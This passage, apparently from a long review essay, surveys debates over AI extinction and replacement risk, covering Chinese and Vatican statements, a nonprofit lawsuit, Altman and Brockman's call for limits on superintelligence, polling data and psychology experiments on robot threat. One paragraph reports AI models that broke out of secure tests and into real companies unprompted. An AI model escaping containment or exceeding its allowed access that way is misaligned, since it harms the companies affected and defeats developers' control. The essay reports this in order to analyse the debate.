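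Qing Yuan devotes one sentence to extinction and several paragraphs to inequality between countries. According to World Bank figures cited in the essay, a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. The essay also criticises unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. It thus treats runaway models, criminals and rival governments as the dangers, and international cooperation as the remedy. A follow-up on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), calls for safety "red lines", early-warning systems and a leading role for the United Nations, so that AI always stays under human control. It proposes starting with uncontroversial projects such as disaster relief.

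Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said the essay contained the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs (2026), who quotes him in *Trump on superintelligence*, points out that the essay contains no call to slow down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

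Pope Leo XIV has focused on what people might hand over to machines. *Newsweek* describes his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), as a teaching on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Catholic World News reported that in October he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and that people must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. The danger in these remarks is that people will use machines to avoid answering for their own decisions. He wants stronger institutions, especially international ones, because he thinks many of the ethical principles are already known.

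A gathering at the Vatican that July dealt with extinction more directly. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) warns that AI built into nuclear systems leaves little time for human judgement in a crisis, or even replaces it. In the extinction the participants fear, artificial beings would not take humanity's place.

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to *Claims Journal*, the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, which courts normally apply to things like misleading advertisements. They cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, and present the companies as the source of that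 danger.

Later that month Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and that each company show that its safeguards work before going past a limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Their reason is that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

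Altman and Brockman describe how humans could be replaced without anyone dying or intending harm, because the danger lies in the gap in ability between people and machines. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they also think it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, whereas Coxon and Marks blame it for making companies reckless. Altman and Brockman propose that competitors restrain themselves together, which depends on the companies trusting or checking one another.

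### The charge that extinction talk hides present harms

If an algorithm wrongly cuts off a disabled man's benefits, he needs a journalist to report it, a lawyer to challenge it and perhaps a legislator to change the rules. Critics of extinction talk worry that these people will spend their limited time on a catastrophe that may never happen.

Shortly after the extinction statement of May 2023, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* that people should concentrate on the real harm AI causes rather than on "end-of-humanity hype". The Future of Life Institute had cited a well-known paper Bender co-wrote on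 the dangers of large language models, alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as evidence for its letter. Bender plainly did not think the two works supported the same case.

Before ChatGPT was released, some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence were important but could distract from "the pressing issues of the day". One arts and humanities scholar said that thought experiments make the subject very easy to talk about, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there. This warning about vividness is fair, and it also applies to some present harms, because a faked video of a president gets more attention than a faulty benefits system.

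*Big bang, low bar* disputes *Nature*'s view, arguing that people should need less evidence to take a possible disaster seriously when it would be enormous. But this principle, like Russell's cliff, gives no way to decide how much attention to take away from people such as the man with no benefits.

Many people who warn about extinction deny that anyone has to choose between addressing that risk and addressing present harms. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release that addressing the harms people already feel is crucial. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter on "both present harms and emerging threats". By March 2026 the Institute was working with the state of Florida on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI, including companion apps. *Worries about AI are usually complements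 not substitutes* makes the general claim in its title.

The break-ins of 2026 support that claim. Marks cited AI models that had hacked their way out of secure tests and into real companies without being asked to. This was an ordinary harm to the companies, which had servers to repair and customers to reassure, but Marks also saw it as evidence that developers cannot reliably control what they build. A law requiring developers to report such incidents would help address both the present harm and the fear of losing control. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms leads to the same conclusion.

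But some remedies for one concern can make the other worse. Suppose a government licensed only three companies to train powerful AI. Inspectors could watch three companies more closely than three hundred, which might make an AI takeover less likely. But those companies would also gain a great deal of power over prices, jobs and public information, which many critics already fear. Someone who sincerely holds both concerns would still have to decide which matters more in this case.

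Campaigners have a practical reason to discuss nearer harms as well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and cannot connect the end of the species with their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If this is right, talk of extinction is too weak to crowd out other worries for most people, though it may still do so among officials and donors.

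### Does it also flatter the companies?

A warning that a product could kill everyone can also advertise the product's power. VandeHei and Allen describe critics who suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations, and of inviting regulation that would mainly benefit established companies. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

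The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *多位AI研究人员警告人工智能可能带来灭绝风险* (2026), which counted warnings from seven insiders in four days, describes how researchers who fear disaster but keep building AI justify their work. They tell themselves that they can do more good by staying, or that their own company is more careful than its rivals. By this reasoning, falling behind would endanger the public, so they have a duty to speed up. Extinction talk can therefore subtly flatter a company by making it look heroic, as well as making its product look powerful.

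Coxon tried to preempt the charge by writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He told the news site Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but it does not settle the motives of colleagues who stayed, and he could still be wrong about what AI will do.

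The lawsuit makes it harder to believe that marketing fully explains the executives' warnings. Lawyers for Public Citizen are using those warnings as grounds for shutting down the work, a risk that advertising rarely creates. The executives may not have foreseen this, though.

VandeHei and Allen spent months talking with dozens of people at these companies and think it would be reckless to ignore these insiders, because they see models that the public has not seen. They also concede that the warnings are vague and "impossible to validate". Huxiu advises separating what researchers have observed, what they infer from it and what they imagine, and asking whether independent evaluators can access the evidence. The break-ins belong to the first category and Hubinger's 10% to the second.

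### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested experimentally whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they recruited 10,800 people online for three studies between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

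In each study, Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The third study included all three.

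Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. If it does, people who read about extinction should rate those harms lower than the control group does. On a five-point scale, they rated AI's capability to cause extinction higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They also rated its capability to cause immediate harm higher, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the difference in the third was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

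One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the adjustment, this difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The drop in the second study was therefore probably a fluke, although a critic could fairly ask for another test.

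In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include the end of humanity. Perhaps people who think extinction is very unlikely find it hard to judge how much it would matter.

In a University of Zurich announcement, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The experiments support him well on the opinions of individual readers, but they measured those opinions soon after a single set of five headlines. Years of repetition might have a different effect.

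A more serious limit is that someone can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, so worrying more about one doesn't require worrying less about the other. But a foundation that gives $10 million to research on superintelligence cannot give the same $10 million to lawyers for people whom algorithms have wronged. Newspapers also have limited space on the front page, and legislatures have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi did not study editors, donors or lawmakers, so the critics could be right about institutions even if they are wrong about the public.

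### Headlines, grants and laws

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) is the largest study of coverage cited here. It draws on 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024, nearly 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023, and 57 interviews with AI professionals. A computer program grouped words that were used in similar contexts in the articles and posts, and the researchers named the groups themselves.

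Job replacement and existential risk formed separate topics. On Twitter, the words nearest to the existential-risk cluster were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Those nearest to job replacement included "displaced", "lose their", "wages" and "being replaced". In newspapers, too, "replace" belonged to the cluster about jobs. None of the topics the researchers list is about machines taking humanity's place while people live on. Journalists and Twitter users evidently had common words for losing a job and for everybody dying, but perhaps not for this third possibility. This may be one reason readers so easily take "AI will replace us" to mean unemployment.

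The clusters show that newspapers and Twitter users discussed both fears, but not whether one crowded out the other. Testing that would require comparing, for example, how often the same newspapers reported on biased algorithms before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. Even then, the result could depend on whether one counts the articles about bias or measures their share of all AI coverage. ChatGPT had made AI a much bigger subject by that time, so the number might have risen while the share fell. The number probably matters more to the man who lost his benefits, as long as people read the articles.

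In at least one case, lawmakers have acted on both concerns together. In autumn 2025 the governor of California signed one law that makes AI developers disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents, and another that requires chatbots to have safeguards against suicide and to remind children that they are not talking to a person. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* praises both laws. This one case does not prove that attention is unlimited, since nobody can know what other bills the legislators might have written instead. To test whether work on extinction takes money from work on present harms, researchers would have to follow particular donors over time and see whether grants for the first replaced grants for the second or added to them.

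### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

People who argue about AI in public often seem to talk past one another. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out where these arguments diverge. They used transcripts of 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026, of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-running interview programme popular with technologists.

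Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, each extracted the guests' conclusions about AI and the premises that supported them. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions with the source and produced a final one. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They also filled in unstated premises, which about three-quarters of the arguments needed. Two human reviewers checked 200 arguments. They found nothing invented, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them.

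Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones by different speakers, including people who had never met. For each pair whose conclusions conflicted, they used the models to look for "root" disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. Conclusions conflicted in 82% of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk. On companionship with AI, the figure was only 26%, because optimists and pessimists often made claims that could both be true.

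The table gives the share of disagreements of each type. The number in brackets is the share expected if people were equally likely to disagree about any kind of premise.

| Debate | Causes | Forecasts | Current facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40.1% (28.6%) | 25.7% (10.7%) | 19.0% (38.6%) | 11.1% (16.6%) |
| Jobs | 37.8% (29.0%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.7% (15.8%) |
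| Companionship | 42.3% (24.0%) | 10.7% (12.1%) | 6.9% (34.2%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

The companionship figures for values count all disagreements, and the other figures count only root ones.

Disputes about extinction and jobs are mainly about causes and forecasts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good systems protecting people from bad ones much as spam filters protect them from spam. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like writing the most complicated program in history without a single mistake, and that people would not get a second chance. On jobs, commentators disagree over whether new work will appear, as it did after earlier inventions, or whether a machine that can think breaks that pattern.

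Causes were also the largest source of disagreement about companionship, but values and definitions mattered more than in the other two debates. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argues that conversations with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute her measurements. He thinks real human contact is better, so he may not see less loneliness with an artificial partner as the benefit Kuyda does, and more data on loneliness would not settle their disagreement. The larger role of values and definitions is a tentative finding, because the companionship debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions and the difference could be due to chance.

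The guests of one podcast are also a narrow group. Many are scientists and technologists, who may be more inclined than others to argue about mechanisms. Koçak and colleagues analyse what guests said and make no claim about why.

They hope their results show where evidence could help. Events will show whether a forecast about jobs was right, and experiments can test some claims about causes. They worry that such disputes may harden into conflicts of identity and value, which evidence is much less able to resolve. That had not fully happened in the United States by 2025, when Bannon and Rice, an adviser to Barack Obama, signed the same statement.

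The pattern might also change with different opponents. Unlike LeCun and Yampolskiy, Faggella and Kulveit disagree about whether humanity should survive. They could agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree over whether a machine successor would carry on what people care about, much as Kuyda and Huberman disagree over whether an artificial friend is a friend.

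## How many people hold these fears, and how much depends on the question?

Most people have not spent years thinking about human extinction, as many podcast guests and AI researchers have. A pollster may be the first person to ask them about it, and their answers depend heavily on how the pollster asks. In June 2025, 43% of Americans told YouGov (2025) that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. That August, when YouGov asked Americans to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 16% chose robots or AI.

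### The polls of September 2026

In the weeks after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, the London company Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for *Politico*, from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

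The 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combines three groups who saw a risk. Without the people who called the risk moderate, it falls to 37%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The poll asked how large the risk was, not how people felt about it, so it doesn't show that they were terrified. Someone may also be almost certain that AI "could" end humanity, as a large asteroid could, and still expect that it won't.

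The majority was larger still in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), which reported that 73% of American adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". But people could agree to this more easily than to *Politico*'s version, because AI could threaten human survival without ending humanity.

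Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. These answers differ only in who causes the harm, so the result doesn't show that most Americans fear ordinary harm more than extinction. A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone would fall under the first answer, while an AI agent that broke into companies around the world and stole their money would fall under the second.

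Most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). "Harm people" could mean anything from stealing a password to killing everyone, so this result is weak evidence of how many people fear extinction.

The CBS headline said that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Politico*'s poll seems to conflict with this, since 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. The difference may come from the answers each poll offered. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose to slow down, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Some *Politico* respondents who wanted a pause might have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

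In Britain, YouGov asked on 10 September whether AI "ending all human life" was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This question is stricter than the American ones about concern, since someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% may call it unrealistic but still be very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings, though about AI's effects in general.

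The warnings' effect on public opinion is hard to measure because that requires asking the same question before and after them. Quinnipiac repeated one question, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. But people could easily have become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily lives.

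### What people name without a prompt

Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years, without suggesting any answers. It estimates that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% a pandemic. A quarter would name an asteroid, a solar flare or something else from space, and only 9% would name AI.

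In 2023, when YouGov gave people a list and let them pick up to three causes, 17% picked AI or robots. When people wrote their own answers instead, the share naming AI was lower by almost half, so the list seems to have reminded people of AI. The real effect may be bigger than these figures suggest, because nearly everyone who wrote their own answers gave three, while people with the list picked about two on average. That should have made every cause more common in the unprompted survey, and climate change did rise, from 38% to 58%. Rethink Priorities guesses that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly.

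Asking people how concerned they are produces much higher numbers. Four months after the British survey, YouGov polled 1,110 American adults, and 36% were concerned that AI might end the human race, according to MarketingProfs. Nationality probably explains little of the gap between the British 9% and the American 36%, because about 7% of Americans named AI in an earlier survey that let them write their own answers.

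The lower figure leaves out some people who fear AI, because respondents could give only three answers. Anyone who thought nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic were all more likely to end humanity could not also choose AI. But questions about concern probably exaggerate the fear. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how concerned they were about the end of the human race, before mentioning any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same survey, 46% were concerned about AI causing it and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be concerned about the human race ending. Mentioning a vivid cause seems to make some people concerned.

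A quarter of the people in that survey were also at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, but only 2% chose aliens from YouGov's list in August 2025. Some people will apparently say they are "somewhat concerned" about almost any disaster a pollster describes. The share who chose AI from the list was still about a third of the share who were concerned about it in the other survey, so the fear of AI is much more than a tendency to agree with pollsters.

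The order of the questions mattered less. YouGov first asked 20,810 Americans about AI and extinction right after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics suspected that this had frightened people. In the second poll, YouGov moved that warning later and let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race. The total was 46% both times.

YouGov has asked its question about concern several times. The share of respondents who were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, then rose to 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. AI systems improved throughout this period, so concern did not simply follow their abilities.

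Many people who worry about extinction do not expect it. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%.

Fears of other harms are more common than fear of human extinction. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% the year before. That is a forecast, so it isn't directly comparable with a measure of concern. YouGov made a fairer comparison when it asked Americans how concerned they were about several possible effects of technology in general, including AI. It found that 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 41% about a technology ending the human race.

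### Who is most afraid?

In two YouGov surveys that asked different questions, young people were about twice as likely as old people to express fear of AI ending humanity, although the totals were very different. In April 2023, 60% of Americans under 30 were concerned about this, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. When people had to choose from the list in 2025, 21% of the younger group and 11% of the older group chose AI.

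Using AI does not seem to reassure people. In the 2023 survey, 63% of those who used AI tools fairly often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The gap may partly reflect age, if young people use AI more.

Political differences are newer. WIOD's *Poll* (August 2023) reported on a YouGov survey in which Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to see AI as a possible threat to the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the two sides' views have since diverged. The difference is even wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), but that poll asked about AI's risks in general.

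| Date and source | What people answered | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, YouGov | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| August 2023, WIOD | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% of Democrats | 78% of Republicans |
| August 2025, YouGov | Chose AI among up to three likely causes of extinction | 12% of Democrats | 18% of Republicans |
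| Early 2026, YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans |
| September 2026, YouGov | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| September 2026, The Express Tribune | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
| September 2026, YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |

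Conservatives were about as concerned in 2026 as in 2023, so the whole gap comes from a change among liberals. President Trump has dismissed the warnings about extinction, which might have kept his supporters' concern from rising, though none of these polls tests that. Most Trump voters still saw at least a moderate risk, and Trump voters were as likely as Harris voters to call it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity.

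Surprisingly, Republicans chose AI more often than Democrats did in August 2025. This is probably because 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans. Rethink Priorities suggests a similar explanation for its British survey, in which voters for the right-wing Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI and were less likely than others to name climate change.

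### What AI researchers said in 2023

One might expect people who build AI systems to judge the danger better than the public. The best-known survey of them drew 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, before many of the advances that alarmed Coxon and his colleagues. It worded its question about extinction in several ways, one of which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

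The mean is so much higher because some researchers gave very large probabilities. If nine people say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.5%. A journalist can make the same survey sound more alarming by reporting the mean instead of the median.

The word "or" in the question is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to separate the fears, because it combines extinction with a permanent loss of power. A researcher who fears only extinction, and thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, should answer 5%. So should a researcher who fears only replacement, and thinks there is a 5% chance that people will live permanently under machines. Carlsmith's estimate combines the two outcomes in the same way.

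AI researchers may also be more or less worried than other people, as Kestin and Soares point out. They understand the technical obstacles to making AI safe, which could make them more worried. But people who think AI is likely to be catastrophic may be less willing to make a career of it, so a survey of AI researchers may miss some of the most frightened experts.

### Can a talk or an article change people's minds?

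Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Soares put the researchers' question to the audience at a public event there on 11 March 2026. About 180 people came to the event, which was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin then discussed it with him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, the organisers asked people how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment was, assuming AI companies could carry on largely unhindered.

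Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but 54 gave the same answer both times and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The largest shift was among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimates and none of whom lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but that group is too small to establish a trend.

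Before Soares spoke, 93% of this audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll in 2023 and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with Soares, even though the poll was anonymous. Soares also helped write the study. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted until the following week.

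Critics of AI companies also worry that describing AI in human terms makes people overestimate what it can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 people in the United States between January and May 2026. Most read seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Where some read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", others read "the mechanisms behind them".

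Before and after reading, people answered questions on five subjects, including whether humans might lose control of AI and whether it would replace human workers. Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to their answers. But another 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophic dangers from AI, and their views changed substantially. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction had also made people rate AI as more dangerous. Readers may have heard for years that AI "thinks", but a warning that it may soon rival nuclear weapons gives them a new claim to think about.

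Hou and colleagues measured only immediate effects, and they say years of exposure to human terms might still change people's views. Extinction was not one of their five subjects, so the experiment cannot show whether such language makes people more afraid of extinction.

### Does any poll ask about replacement?

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute in September and October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which mentioned that critics warn of extreme risks. They then judged whether each of six risks was a good or bad reason not to develop it. Sixty-six percent said potential extinction was a good reason, and 65% said the same of AI replacing human decision-making.

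All six risks scored between 61% and 66%, which suggests that many people were expressing a general opinion of superhuman AI and not comparing one risk with another. The nearly equal figures for extinction and replacement therefore do not show that people fear them equally. Another 23% called potential extinction a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI. Some of them may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, and others may have misread the question and meant that extinction is bad. "Replacing human decision-making" is also vague, since it could mean that machines rule the world or that a computer decides who gets a mortgage.

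Support for an AI ban does not show which fear people have. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that 63% of Americans supported banning smarter-than-human AI in 2023. A translator who wants to keep her job could support that ban, and so could someone who expects machines to kill everyone. The paper also found that 69% would ban AI that can have good and bad experiences, yet 38% would give such AI legal rights. Someone can consistently hold both views, just as a person can oppose breeding a new kind of animal and still want to protect any that exist.

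None of these polls measures whether people fear that machines will take humanity's place while humans live on. Suppose someone expects and dreads a future in which everyone is comfortable but machines make every important decision and nobody can ever take that power back. She could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is not at all concerned about human survival. A pollster could compare the two fears by asking half the sample how likely and how bad that future would be, and asking the other half the same questions about a future in which everyone dies.

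## Why does the thought of being replaced disturb people?

Fear of injury or hunger cannot explain why someone would dread a comfortable life under machines. Social psychology's distinction between realistic and identity threats may help explain it. A realistic threat endangers a group's safety, jobs or resources, while an identity threat endangers its distinctiveness and sense of worth. When a hospital buys software that reads X-rays, a radiologist who fears for her salary feels a realistic threat. If she keeps her salary but no longer believes her skill is special, she feels an identity threat.

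### Robots that look too human

*Blurring human-machine distinctions* (Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, 2016) proposes that people want a clear line around their own group, and that a robot that could pass for a person blurs the line around humanity. The paper compares such a robot to an impostor. In earlier research, gay participants thought that a straight person who claimed to be gay blurred the boundaries of their group. People may react to an android in much the same way, even though it does not decide to deceive anyone.

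In the first study, 182 Italians each looked at photographs of one kind of robot. Some saw plainly mechanical robots, such as one shaped like a snake. Others saw humanoids, which have a head and limbs but are obviously machines, or androids, which copy the human body down to the skin and hair. They then rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that the robot seemed to lessen the value of human existence, that it could damage relations between people, that someone could easily use it for evil, and that it would soon control humans.

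The average rating was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The gap between androids and mechanical robots is about three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), which psychologists would call fairly large. But the midpoint of the scale is 4, so even the people who saw androids disagreed on average.

In the second study, 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, rated all three kinds of robot. They rated androids 4.16 for damage and mechanical robots 2.78. They also rated androids much higher for blurring the boundary between humans and machines (4.47 against 1.73). Seeing the robots side by side may have widened these gaps, because it encourages people to compare them.

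Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *I, Robot*, repeated the work in the Netherlands in three studies with 55, 60 and 67 participants, mostly young women. Each time, androids scored more than two points higher for damage than mechanical robots, and the result held when the researchers switched to new photographs. In the first study, practically all of the gap between androids and mechanical robots went together with the feeling that the boundary was blurred.

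This evidence supports the theory less strongly than it seems to. Participants said in the same questionnaire whether they could mistake the robot for a person, whether it made them wonder how robots and humans differ, and whether it could do damage. The first two questions are nearly the same, and someone who simply finds androids creepy may agree with all three.

Both teams also asked people whether the robots seemed to have minds. If people fear a rival mind, their answers should help explain why the robots seem threatening. Ferrari and colleagues found that the answers did not. Müller and colleagues found that the robots' apparent minds explained some of the blurring in one of six comparisons in one study and three of six in another. A photograph is a poor way to show a mind, though, so these experiments are better evidence about faces than about AI systems without faces.

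### Robots that outdo people or disobey them

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, varied what robots could do as well as how they looked. They showed 311 American adults a four-minute documentary-style film of an interviewer talking to either Geminoid HI-2, an android modelled on its engineer, or NAO, a humanoid robot that is clearly not a person. Some participants heard that the new robots could outperform people at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. Others heard only that the robots could do these things.

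Everyone then rated five statements about realistic threat, including one about job losses, and five about identity threat. One identity statement was that advances in robotics are "challenging the very essence of what it means to be human". The table gives the average answers, on scales from 1 to 7 for threat and from 1 to 10 for support for robotics research.

| Robot in the film | What viewers heard | Realistic threat | Identity threat | Support for research |
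|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Robots outperform people | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android | No comparison with people | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| NAO | Robots outperform people | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| NAO | No comparison with people | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Viewers felt more threatened by the android than by NAO only when they also heard that robots outperform humans. The difference was then about 0.6 standard deviations for identity threat and 0.5 for realistic threat. The particular combination of looks and ability explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

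People who heard only that robots like NAO could beat them at chess and tennis felt no more threatened than people who heard no comparison. Disbelief probably doesn't explain this, because 85 people in a pilot study judged the two robots about equally capable. The result is evidence against the simple idea that people cannot bear a machine that outdoes them.

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, instead varied the robots' obedience. Americans watched a video of robots doing various tasks. Some learned that the robots could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow them. Those who learned that the robots could disregard commands felt more realistic threat and more identity threat, disliked robots more and were more opposed to robotics research. Realistic threat often explained the dislike and the opposition better than identity threat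 did. In the earlier experiment, too, opposition to research correlated more strongly with realistic threat (0.45) than with identity threat (0.30). People seem to oppose robots at least as much because robots might harm them as because robots make humans seem less unique.

The two feelings are hard to separate completely. In the 2016 experiment they had a correlation of 0.65, so people who felt one strongly usually felt the other too. Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, found something similar when 125 people met a virtual-reality character they believed to be a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Participants' sense of control over the situation and their attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt. The researchers did not vary either factor, so the result does not establish that these factors caused the sense of threat.

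### What people do when a machine catches up

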